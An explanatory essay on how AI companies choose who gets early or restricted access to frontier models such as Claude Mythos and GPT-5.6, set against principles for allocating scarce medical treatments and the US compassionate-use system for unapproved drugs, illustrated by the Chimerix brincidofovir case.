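# Who gets early access to frontier AI models: fairness and safety in allocation

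## What early access to an AI model is, and why someone must choose who gets it

Early access to an AI model means that chosen outsiders can use it before the public can. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had one, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners that received it, including the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations. By 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026), Indian payment companies were pressing Anthropic to let them look for weaknesses in their own systems. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, but Australia's four biggest banks were still waiting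 to learn when they would get the model, according to Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*. These banks had much the same reason to want it as JPMorganChase did. Anthropic had to choose among the many organisations that wanted the model, and it had no established rule for doing so.

### Early access and restricted release

Early access ends when the public gets the model. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, previewed a family of models called GPT-5.6. A small group of organisations could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, while ChatGPT's users could not. OpenAI promised general release "in the coming weeks" in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the models later appeared in ChatGPT, so those left out of the preview had to wait some weeks for access.

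In a restricted release, only approved users can use the model, and the company has set no date for a public release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model released this way, a successor to Mythos Preview that the company offers only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks). People outside the programme who want Mythos 5.2 have to apply for it, since no public release is scheduled.

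The line between the two arrangements is less clear in practice because it depends on a company's plans, which can change. OpenAI's launch post gave a timeline of weeks, but its help page for customers, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, stated that the company had announced no date for general availability. Someone who read only the help page could not have told which arrangement this was. The difference still matters for fairness because an indefinite refusal needs a better justification than a three-week delay, unless three weeks is enough time for an attack.

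### What a company can grant

The phrase "has access" doesn't specify what an organisation can do with a model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gave the first careful account of the differences, sorting access into five categories.

- *Sampling* is ordinary use: the user sends a prompt and gets an output. A fuller form also shows the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment, or lets the user change how the system picks among them.
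- *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, on the user's own examples or towards the user's own objective.
- *Inspecting* means looking at the model's internals, such as its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
- *Modifying* means changing those internals while the model runs, for instance setting one component to zero to see what the model does without it.
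- *Meta* covers everything around the model: its training data, earlier snapshots, sister models of other sizes, and facts about how the developer built it.

Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out which research needs which kind of access. Sampling was largely enough for evaluation, which measures what a model can do, but not for interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside. Of 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models the researchers' own organisation had built, nine studied openly downloadable models, and none relied solely on a company's programming interface. Employees of AI companies wrote 37 of the 66 papers and used in-house models in 26 of them, while academics wrote 18 and used in-house models in one. Seven interviewees, all academics, reported that lack of access often decided whether a project happened.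 The sample is small and dates from early 2023, but it shows that the kind of access affects who can study what.

Companies now also grant extra usage and reduced-safeguard versions, neither of which has its own category in that scheme. Public users face caps on usage. A subscriber paying $200 a month for ChatGPT, for example, gets 200 messages a week with the GPT-6 Pro model. A company can raise a favoured user's cap or cover the bill by granting credits, which helps a doctoral student who must run an experiment thousands of times. A reduced-safeguard version has some or all safeguards removed for approved testers or defenders (organisations that use a model to find and fix flaws in software they make or depend on). Testers need it because a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have fulfilled the request. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for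 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts querying a version without refusals as part of even the shallowest useful testing. The paper also includes time among the things a company grants. Two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it.

The risks of these grants are too different in kind to rank from safe to dangerous, with ordinary use at one end and a view of the internals at the other. A reduced-safeguard version can help its user carry out a cyberattack. Access to output probabilities mostly threatens the company's trade secrets, since a skilled user can use them to work out the model's size and design. Letting people download the model carries another risk because, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, nobody can take a downloaded model back. A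 company that keeps the model on machines it controls can quickly end a user's access.

### Four reasons for letting outsiders in

Companies give early access for at least four reasons, and each one points to different people.

The first is testing. Before release, a developer may want an outside evaluator to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Very few organisations can do this well, and they need deep access early enough for their results to affect the release. Much of their value comes from their independence, yet the developer usually picks them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion, and access to internals remains highly limited. Testing can also require ordinary users. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview partly to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which a few experts in breaking models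 cannot determine.

A developer that wants early access to protect others would choose different recipients. If a model can find flaws that attackers would exploit, the developer may want the flaws fixed before attackers have a comparable model. The best recipients are then those whose repairs protect the most other people, regardless of what they gain themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) lists the priority recipients as internet-critical companies and maintainers of open-source software, the freely shared code inside many other products. But the organisations that can do most with a model are seldom those that most need help. According to an article in Lawfare, neither Anthropic's small group of recipients nor OpenAI's larger one came with a concrete strategy for strengthening the defences of those most in need.

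For research, giving many people access matters more than giving it early, because nobody knows in advance which laboratory will have the good idea, and a researcher often needs a stable, affordable model more than a new one. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes open to academic researchers. Six granted credits, two granted seats (user accounts), one granted computing time and one granted a mixture. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. Lavinda also followed one award as the researcher who had won it. The award was a workspace with 25 seats, which the university's rules required its IT department to review. Eighteen days after the request, the only response was an automated ticket. This is a single case reported by an interested party, but it suggests that awards should not be counted as use.

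The fourth reason is commercial. A preview lets important customers build products on a model before its general release, and lets the company find out what they will pay for. It is reasonable to choose good customers for this, but problems arise when the same list has to serve other purposes too. The GPT-5.6 preview was open only to invited organisations that had an OpenAI account representative, with no application form or waiting list. Yet OpenAI also presented the models as its strongest yet for cybersecurity and spoke of getting such abilities to defenders. Its help page said that membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for verified defenders, did not by itself bring access to the preview. A security team that OpenAI had already checked could therefore be left out because it had no account representative.

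### Why places are scarce

An AI model is a file of numbers, and its developer can run another copy for the cost of the computing. Fifty organisations can use it for a month without diminishing it for the fifty-first, whereas each dose of a scarce drug that a hospital gives one patient leaves one fewer for the next. The shortage of early access must therefore have another cause.

The need to choose who gets early access comes mostly from the risk of misuse, the reason Anthropic gives for restricting its Mythos models. Finding a software flaw to fix it involves many of the same steps as finding one to exploit it, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* Anthropic calls it "a major challenge" to build safeguards strong and precise enough to tell the two apart. Until it can, it has to judge the user instead of the request. The risk of misuse supports setting a standard that applicants must meet,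 but not a fixed number of places, because a thousand well-known software maintainers may well be safer than ten strangers.

Security is a related worry, because even an honest user may have a careless contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Every organisation admitted adds staff and suppliers who might leak access. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reported that organisations joining in the June expansion first had to meet security requirements, which is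 presumably easier for a large bank than for two volunteers maintaining a code library.

Computing capacity is the limit most like the drug, because an hour of processor time spent on one user is gone for the others. How scarce it was in the Mythos case is disputed. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that US officials turned down a plan to add roughly 70 companies, partly because they believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. "Compute is not a constraint", an Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Both sides had an interest in their version. Even if the officials were right, capacity can be divided much more finely than places, so a company that is short of it has reason to lower everyone's cap and admit more users before turning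 anyone away.

Staff time also limits access. Employees have to check who each applicant is, negotiate terms, set up secure accounts and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may have few people with the experience to do this. They suggest standard protocols and a dedicated liaison for each evaluation. A staff shortage creates a queue but eases as the company hires.

Governments can also limit who gets access. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 preview small at the government's request, but publicly objected to making that the normal procedure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for foreign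 nationals, including its own employees, and lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

These differences from the drug case change what a company owes to the people it refuses. A doctor can tell a patient who was refused a drug that someone else needed the dose. An AI developer can rarely offer that explanation, because refusing one applicant frees nothing for the next unless processors or reviewers are scarce. The developer therefore needs another reason, usually something about the applicant. But early access is also valuable partly because others lack it. A head start over attackers helps defenders and everyone who relies on their software. A firm that gets a new model a month before its rivals also benefits from their exclusion, but the public gets nothing in return.

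### Four questions for any scheme

Any scheme for early access or restricted release has to settle four matters, whether or not the company writes the answers down.

Eligibility means meeting the conditions required to be considered for access. For the GPT-5.6 preview, these included having an account representative and an invitation.

Priority is the order in which a company serves eligible applicants when there are too few places. Anthropic has named essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers as next in line for Mythos Preview. That favors a water company over a clothing retailer, but it doesn't settle which of two water companies should come first.

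Early access can come with conditions. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. OpenAI lets approved security teams use versions of its models with reduced safeguards, but only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

The developer usually decides who gets early access, and it may also be a supplier, customer or competitor of the applicants. It does not always decide alone. OpenAI told the US government who was taking part in the GPT-5.6 preview, and earlier in the year the White House turned down roughly 70 companies that Anthropic had been ready to admit.

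## Principles for dividing something scarce

Doctors had to decide who gets scarce treatment first long before software companies faced a similar choice. In the 1940s an American expert committee gave penicillin, then new and scarce, to soldiers before civilians, based on how well the drug was likely to work and how soon a soldier could return to duty. In the 1960s committees in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis, considering social worth and dependants as well as medical prospects. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) starts from these two cases and sorts the rules people have proposed into eight principles.

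They distinguish insufficient principles, which rest on something that matters but leave out other things that matter too, from flawed principles, which include something that should not count at all, either by its nature or because of how people use it in practice. An insufficient principle can still be part of a larger system, but a flawed one spoils any system that includes it. They also deny that "medical need" is a neutral criterion. Doctors can predict how long a patient would live with a new liver, but that prediction doesn't settle whether living longer should give her priority.

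### Treating people equally

Nobody can split a heart between two patients, so treating them equally has to mean giving them equal chances, which a *lottery* does directly. It is quick, needs little information about the recipients and is hard to corrupt. It also ensures that a tiny difference between two patients does not determine which of them lives. But when the difference is large, a lottery may give a liver to someone who will gain four months instead of someone who would gain 40 years. Persad and colleagues therefore call the lottery insufficient, but keep it for choices between roughly equal candidates.

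*First come, first served* favors people who are well informed, travel quickly and don't have to arrange time off work or child care. Well-off Americans have also joined several organ waiting lists at once. The American Thoracic Society has defended the principle for intensive-care beds as a natural lottery, and it spares doctors from taking a respirator away from one patient to give it to a later arrival. "Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" rejects it as flawed in practice because it lets wealth and connections determine who gets treated.

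### Priority to the worst off

*Sickest first* gives the treatment to whoever has the worst prospects without it. Emergency rooms work this way, as does much liver and heart allocation. The principle fits a strong conviction that one must rescue a person who is about to die, and it makes sense in a temporary shortage, when the others can wait. In a lasting shortage, it can defeat its own purpose. Suppose one liver is available for two patients, one acutely ill and the other with a liver disease that is slowly getting worse. The acutely ill patient gets the organ. When the other patient's liver fails, perhaps leaving him worse off than the first ever was, there may be none left. Some transplant centres have also misrepresented their patients' health to move them up the list. Persad and colleagues judge the principle inherently flawed because they consider how ill someone is today morally arbitrary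 when doctors cannot save everyone.

*Youngest first* treats people as worse off the less life they have had. Someone who dies at 20 has had far less than someone who dies at 70. Priority by age also differs from priority by race or sex because everyone passes through different ages. Applied strictly, though, the rule puts a two-month-old girl ahead of a 20-year-old woman, and most people find the woman's death worse because she has formed plans and others have put years of care into her. The rule also ignores whether the young patient will survive for long. The paper classes it as insufficient.

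### The greatest total benefit

*Saving the most lives* seems easy to defend. Other things being equal, it is better to save five people than one, and the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the worth of their lives. American organ rules departed from this principle when they let one patient receive a heart, a lung and a liver that could have saved three people separately. But other things are seldom equal. A hospital might have to choose between one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Counting lives favours the three, although saving them adds only half as many years of life in total.

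*Prognosis*, or saving the most life-years, counts those years instead. If a year of life is good, more years are presumably better. But a simple total does not depend on who gets the years. An extra year for a person of 80 counts the same as one for a person who would otherwise die at 20, and one year each for 30 people counts the same as 30 years for one. Persad and colleagues find both ways of counting relevant but neither sufficient.

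### Social usefulness

*Instrumental value* gives priority to people who will go on to help others. In an influenza pandemic, for example, the workers who make the vaccine might get it first, because vaccinating them protects everyone who is waiting for a dose, not because their lives count for more. Letting a committee decide who is useful is dangerous. The Seattle dialysis committee favoured parents and churchgoers, and two critics wrote that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau" with kidney failure. People also change their behaviour to qualify, as American students did when studying won them deferment from military service. "Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" limits the principle to some public health emergencies and to people whom nobody else could replace.

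*Reciprocity* gives people priority for what they have already done. A person who once donated a kidney and now needs one has a good case for priority, as may volunteers who took risks in vaccine research. But rewarding patients for having lived healthily can lead hospitals to make intrusive inquiries. People who gave up little may also claim priority, though laboratory staff who produced a vaccine at no serious risk to themselves have a much weaker case than the kidney donor. Persad and colleagues restrict reciprocity to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses.

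### Combining the principles

Each of the remaining principles reflects something that matters but leaves out something else, so the paper recommends combining them. But a system that combines principles can still include bad ones. The points systems for American organ transplants that the paper examined considered the match between donor and recipient, but they also used waiting time and current illness, the two principles the paper rejects.

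"Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" proposes a "complete lives system" that combines youngest first, prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries, and adds instrumental value in emergencies. The system aims to let as many people as possible live a complete life. A patient's chance of treatment rises through childhood, is highest between roughly 15 and 40, and then falls. Adolescents come before infants because they have already received years of education and care, and can form long-term plans. The paper limits the system to life-saving treatments that are persistently scarce, such as heart transplants, where refusing a heart to one person makes it available to another.

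Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, object that this system lacks the secure moral foundations and practical guidance it needs. If the worst off are those who have had the fewest years, infants should come first. Evidence about public opinion gives the system little support either. In a survey that Persad and colleagues had cited in their favour, 76% of people ranked a five-year-old first among patients aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, while 13% ranked the 20-year-old first. Kerstein and Bognar also defend treating the sickest first, arguing that other patients' competing needs don't make present illness irrelevant.

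In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) reply to their critics that they meant to offer a framework, not an exact formula. One of the critics' test cases was a choice between one 20-year-old who would gain four years and two 55-year-olds who would gain two years each. The three would favour the 20-year-old, but accept that more than one answer is permissible and that a lottery might be appropriate.

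They also tested Kerstein and Bognar's formula for balancing lives against life-years, which calculates the ratio by which each principle favours one option over the other and selects the option with the larger ratio. Suppose a hospital can give either 30 years each to two people or one week each to 80 people. The two would gain 60 life-years and the 80 about 1.6, a ratio of 37.5 in favour of the two. Counting lives gives 80 against 2, a ratio of 40 in favour of the 80. The formula therefore selects a week for each of the 80, which hardly anyone would accept.

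The example seriously weakens that formula. But it doesn't show that a loose framework is good enough, because two hospitals could apply the complete lives system in good faith and choose different patients. The reply also doesn't address the survey. On sickest first, Persad and colleagues answer that under absolute scarcity, the people in greatest need are those who have not yet had a complete life and could benefit substantially. But that defines need by the idea their critics dispute. It is safer to conclude that sickest first is a poor rule for lasting shortages but a reasonable one for shortages that will soon end.

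### Broome on claims and lotteries

Persad and colleagues use lotteries mainly to choose between candidates who are nearly level. In his essay "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome tried to explain why a lottery is fair. His account begins with *claims*, which are reasons for giving someone a good that are also duties owed to that person. Needing a good doesn't always give someone a claim to it. In an example from Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped before, but very few other people owe her an onion. Similarly, the good that the vaccine workers will do for others is a reason to treat them first, but it doesn't by itself mean that the hospital owes them this.

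According to Broome, people's claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness, which he thinks is purely about how one person fares compared with others. Oddly, this means that if two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, a doctor who throws the dose away treats them with perfect fairness. She still does something terrible, because fairness is only one of the things that matter and the good of saving a patient usually outweighs it.

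A doctor who simply chooses which patient gets the dose gives the other's equal claim no weight. If she tosses a coin, the result is still unequal because one patient goes without, but both have had the same chance. The coin toss is therefore less fair than wasting the dose and fairer than choosing a patient outright. Broome calls the chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Piller notes that many readers take this to mean that a chance of the medicine is a substitute for the medicine, though it would do little to console the patient who loses. He reads Broome as saying only that giving people chances is one way of treating them, and that in this respect the doctor has treated equal claims equally.

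Henning (2015), in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that fairness requires a rescuer to hold a lottery when a lifeboat can reach only one of two castaways. Even Broome doesn't think a lottery is always required. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin would be the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness. Sometimes nobody should get the good. Two competing firms may each prefer that a public resource go to neither of them, and if the benefit is small, they may be right.

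When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance. For a single indivisible good, each person's chance would be the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims. Broome thinks the weaker claimant must get some chance, because a stronger claim should not simply override a weaker one. Hospitals have since used weighted lotteries for scarce drugs.

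Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, finds it highly implausible that fairness requires a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, and that a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger. A weighted lottery would give the medicine to the man with the finger about once in a thousand draws. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk, and nothing unfair in simply giving the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

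Piller answers that a weighted lottery can be fair in one respect and unfair in another, and that we have to compare the two. Suppose two people's claims are weighted 51 to 49. Giving the good directly to the stronger claimant denies a 49% chance to someone whose claim is almost as strong, while a lottery risks only a slightly worse result. If the weights are 90 to 10, skipping the lottery denies the weaker claimant only a 10% chance, while holding it creates a 10% risk that the good goes to someone whose claim is one-ninth as strong. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only between people whose claims are similar.

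This deals with the finger case, but Broome's theory doesn't determine where between 51 to 49 and 90 to 10 the lottery should stop. Piller accepts that people have to judge this for themselves. Measuring the claims is also hard. In a choice between saving one person's arm and another's finger, Piller would accept any share from about 75% to 98% for the arm. Setting the odds of a weighted lottery therefore involves a moral judgement, even if the resulting number looks exact.

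### Daniels and Sabin on agreeing on a procedure

People who accept several of these principles may never agree on how much weight to give each. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed a way to make decisions despite that disagreement in a 1997 article about health insurers, as *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts. By then, some countries with universal health care had set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but critics found the principles too general to settle real cases. Daniels (2000) argues in *Accountability for reasonableness* that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about, for example, how much priority the worst off should have, but may be able to agree on a fair way of deciding. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update also titled *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for a fair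 process.

- *Publicity*: the institution makes its decisions and the grounds for them public.
- *Relevance*: the decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting health needs fairly. Fair-minded people, for Daniels, are those who look for terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another.
- *Revision and appeals*: people whom a decision affects can challenge it, and the institution can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
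- *Enforcement*: someone makes sure that the institution keeps to the other three conditions.

An insurer that refused to pay for a new cancer drug would have to publish its reason. If the reason was that the same money would help more patients if spent on another treatment, a patient might accept it as relevant even while disputing it. She probably would not accept as relevant that shareholders expect a higher dividend. Her doctor could then bring evidence that the drug works unusually well in cases like hers, and a regulator could step in if the insurer refused to look at it.

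The details of such a procedure matter. Daniels draws on a study of committees that made decisions about new medical technologies, in which the one lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. An institution can therefore give members of the public a seat without giving them much influence. The scheme's great attraction is that nobody has to settle the principles beforehand, because the reasons can build up from case to case, as in case law. Daniels and Sabin expect the people affected to find such decisions more acceptable. That is partly a prediction about behaviour, and *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to study it among the groups that commissioned local health services in England.

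### Whether a fair procedure can excuse a bad outcome

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. If one child cuts a cake and picks last, the procedure reliably produces the equal shares that everyone already thought fair. A criminal trial also has a known standard, which is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful jury can reach the wrong verdict. A series of fair bets has no separate standard for the result, and whatever the players end up with is fair because they bet fairly.

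A coin toss between two patients with equal claims is like the fair bet. The loser suffers a great misfortune, but the hospital didn't owe her a better result. Choosing between the patient who would gain 40 years and the one who would gain four months is more like the trial. If a draw favours the second patient, nobody has cheated, but the outcome is still a mistake the hospital could have avoided by using what it knew. A fair procedure can therefore excuse a result that is bad for the loser, but not one that was wrong by a standard available before the procedure began.

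In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) argues that accountability for reasonableness fits none of these classic types neatly, and she does not find that the process clearly makes decisions fair. She suggests the closest description is "constrained pure procedural justice", in which a fair process makes its results fair, but only within limits. Daniels and Sabin themselves name one such limit, that decisions must not be discriminatory.

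If the Seattle committee had published its preference for churchgoers, heard appeals and followed its own rules, it would have met three of the four conditions. Only the fourth, relevance, could rule the preference out. But calling churchgoing irrelevant to who should get dialysis means taking a position on the principles, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. If most of the people consulted had been churchgoers, they might well have found the reason relevant.

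Even reasons that nearly everyone accepts can lead to a bad result. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the process lets cost-effectiveness calculations play a large part, and so can sacrifice individuals' interests for the sake of groups. In an example from Persad and colleagues, capping enough people's teeth can add up to the same total benefit as treating a few people for appendicitis. A committee could explain that calculation in public, hear every appeal and still leave the appendicitis patients without an operation.

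Treating people equally can't make up for withholding what they are owed. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. Every student is marked the same way, so on Broome's account the marking is perfectly fair. The students still have a serious complaint, because each had a claim to have the work read. Piller would say the teacher treated them unjustly but not unfairly, and he grants that other people might use the words differently.

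A defensible outcome does not make up for a poor procedure. One can defend the wartime penicillin rule on the grounds of prognosis and, in a war, instrumental value, but the committee made its choices without public input, so civilians had no say in a rule that put them second. Persad and colleagues hold that people must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system before they can be expected to accept it as legitimate, and that even a fair procedure can't guarantee a just result.

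## Unapproved drugs: how patients get medicines before they are licensed

A drug company may have a promising medicine for years before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, allows the company to sell it. Like an AI developer with an unreleased model, the company has to decide whether to give outsiders early access, but some of the people asking for the drug are about to die. The main way to get an unapproved drug is to join a clinical trial. Some patients can't, because the trial is full, studies a different stage of their disease or takes place too far away. Expanded access, also called compassionate use, is the US system for giving these patients unapproved drugs outside trials.

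*The Accidental Ethicist* (Hobson, 2016) traces the system for giving patients unapproved drugs to the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s. Many patients expected to die before the drug trials ended, and those who joined one might get a placebo without knowing it. The writer Larry Kramer called such trials "ludicrously inhumane" in a 1987 speech. That year, the FDA began to allow emergency and single-patient use of experimental drugs, and it reorganised and extended the rules in 2009.

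### From the doctor's request to the first dose

A patient can't apply to the FDA herself, so her doctor first asks the company developing the drug. If the company agrees, it can add her treatment to the file it already has with the FDA. More often the doctor applies, and the company writes a letter that lets the FDA consult the company's confidential data on the drug's manufacture and toxicity. The doctor then has to supply little more than the patient's details, on a form that takes about 45 minutes to complete, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026).

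The FDA reviews the request next. Section 312.305 of its regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, requires it to make three findings:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and no comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment exists. "Immediately life-threatening" means that death is reasonably likely within months, or that the patient is likely to die early without prompt treatment.
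- The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable for someone with this disease.
- Supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval, or otherwise compromise its development for this use.

For a single patient, the doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient can't get the drug another way, such as by joining a trial. The FDA sometimes disagrees with the doctor about the risk because it has seen safety data from the company's trials. It usually can't show the doctor those data, so the doctor may have to accept a refusal without knowing the full reason.

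The condition about trials protects future patients. A trial typically compares people who take the new drug with people who get a placebo or the standard treatment. If anyone could have the drug by asking, few would risk ending up in the comparison group, and nobody would find out whether the drug works. That matters because only about one in ten drugs that enter the first stage of human trials is approved, according to a study that Hobson cites.

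An ethics board, usually a hospital committee that protects people who take part in research, must also approve the treatment before it begins. For a single patient, the board's chair can approve it alone if the doctor asks. A new single-patient application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA clears it sooner, which it usually does. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone. The doctor can then start at once, but must notify the ethics board within five working days and send the FDA the paperwork within 15. The patient must give informed consent, and when the treatment ends the FDA must receive a summary of the results, including any harm.

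All these criteria concern eligibility. If a company has enough of a drug for ten patients and thirty qualify, the regulations don't determine which ten should get it, so the company has to decide who gets priority.

### Three sizes of programme

The evidence that the FDA demands increases with the number of people who will take the drug.

- *Individual patients* need only meet the conditions above. The FDA generally allows one course of treatment for a fixed period.
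- *Intermediate-size groups* require enough evidence of safety to justify a trial with about the same number of people. There must also be preliminary evidence that the drug works, or at least a plausible way in which it could. Such a programme can supply a drug that nobody is developing, for instance because the disease is too rare for a company to find enough people for a trial.
- *Widespread treatment* is possible only if the company is running a controlled trial to support approval, or has finished its trials, and is actively seeking approval. For a serious disease, the FDA ordinarily wants results from phase 3 trials, the late-stage trials that companies run before applying for approval. It can accept weaker evidence if patients are likely to die within months.

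When many doctors request the same drug for the same purpose, the FDA may ask the company to replace the separate requests with one programme. This saves paperwork and probably makes access fairer, because patients then qualify under a common written standard and depend less on how well their doctors argue for them.

### Why the company's decision matters most

The FDA refuses very few applications to treat individual patients with unapproved drugs. In fiscal year 2023, it allowed 2,261 of the 2,288 new single-patient applications it received, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. From 2019 to 2023, it allowed 17,806 of 17,964, or 99%. More than half of these applications came in fiscal 2020, which included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, but the rate is almost the same without that year. The FDA is somewhat stricter about larger programmes, and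 allowed 313 of the 350 that companies and doctors proposed over the five years, or 89%.

The FDA allows 99% of the requests it receives for unapproved drugs, but the share of patients who get the drug they ask for could be lower. A request normally reaches the FDA only after the company has agreed to supply the drug. The FDA can't compel a company to agree, and its tables don't count the patients whom companies refused. If a company turned down 100 patients and accepted one, and the FDA then allowed that one, the FDA's approval rate would be 100%. "Companies are more likely to say no than the FDA, by far", the former FDA official Peter Lurie said in *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026), a FactCheck.org article.

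Companies have several reasons to refuse. They may have made only enough of the drug for their trials. A small company may lack the staff to run a separate programme or the money to pay for one, since in practice companies give these drugs away. Some worry that patients who could join a trial will ask for the drug directly instead. Companies also consider how likely the drug is to be approved, which six interviewees brought up in *Factors influencing pharmaceutical companies’ decisions to pursue compassionate use programs*, a study based on interviews at ten companies in the Netherlands.

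Companies also fear that the FDA will halt their trials if a very ill patient dies while taking the drug, but the evidence for this fear is weak. Hobson describes an FDA analysis of almost 9,000 requests over a decade, which found two cases in which a patient's bad reaction interrupted a company's trials. In both cases, the trials resumed within months. Investors may react more strongly than the FDA. Chimerix's share price fell when an Ebola patient in Dallas died after taking one of the company's experimental drugs.

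### Josh Hardy and Chimerix

Chimerix was already well known for refusing the same drug, brincidofovir, to seven-year-old Josh Hardy. In early 2014, Josh caught an adenovirus during cancer treatment. The virus usually causes a mild illness, but his immune system was too weak to fight it. His doctors at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis asked Chimerix for the drug. Case reports and early trials suggested that it might help in cases like his, which is more evidence than most patients seeking unapproved drugs have.

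Chimerix had 55 employees and had put most of its effort into brincidofovir. It had once run a compassionate use programme, but the government funding ran out in 2012, and its medical department had since refused hundreds of requests. The company was testing whether the drug could prevent a different viral infection in adults, which it considered the most direct route to approval. The company argued that granting the request could delay the drug reaching the market, according to WRAL's *Family of sick boy 'begging' for use of experimental drug*. Its chief executive, Kenneth Moch, told Hobson, "It wasn't about saving Josh Hardy; it was about saving many Joshes". He also asked how the company could say yes to one patient and no to everyone else.

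Moch was combining two arguments. The first, about total benefit, is weak for a single patient, since a few doses for one boy would hardly have delayed a trial, but it becomes much stronger if the company has to supply hundreds of patients. The second is that people in the same position should get the same answer, so if the company had no good reason to prefer Josh to the patients it had already refused, it had to consider the consequences of treating all of them.

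On 6 March, Josh's mother asked for help on Facebook. Richard Plotkin, a retired lawyer who ran a childhood cancer charity, spread her appeal to more than a million people, and CNN and Fox reported the story within days. On 10 March alone, the company's executives and directors received 15,000 emails and 3,000 telephone calls. Some of the messages were threats, and Moch and his wife moved to a hotel under assumed names.

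On the evening of 11 March, Chimerix announced that it had negotiated a new trial with the FDA in less than 36 hours and that Josh would be the first patient. The Los Angeles Times' *Drugmaker reverses course, offers treatment to stricken 7-year-old* (2014) reported that the trial kept one of the attractions of compassionate use, because everyone in it would get brincidofovir and Josh ran no risk of a placebo. The trial also let the company collect data and avoid setting a precedent for individual exceptions. Less than a month later, Moch was no longer chief executive. He told Hobson that leaving had not been his choice.

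Josh recovered for a time, but his body remained weak and he died at ten, according to KFF Health News' *Young Boy’s Struggle To Survive Sparked Push For Drugs For Terminally Ill*. By August 2015 the trial had enrolled 200 people. Fewer than 40% of the first 85 had died, whereas earlier reports had put the infection's death rate as high as 80%. Because the trial had no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that difference the drug caused.

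The campaign therefore helped many people besides Josh. It also exposed a weakness in the company's position. Chimerix and the FDA designed a trial in less than 36 hours, so they could presumably have designed one earlier for some of the hundreds of patients the company had turned away.

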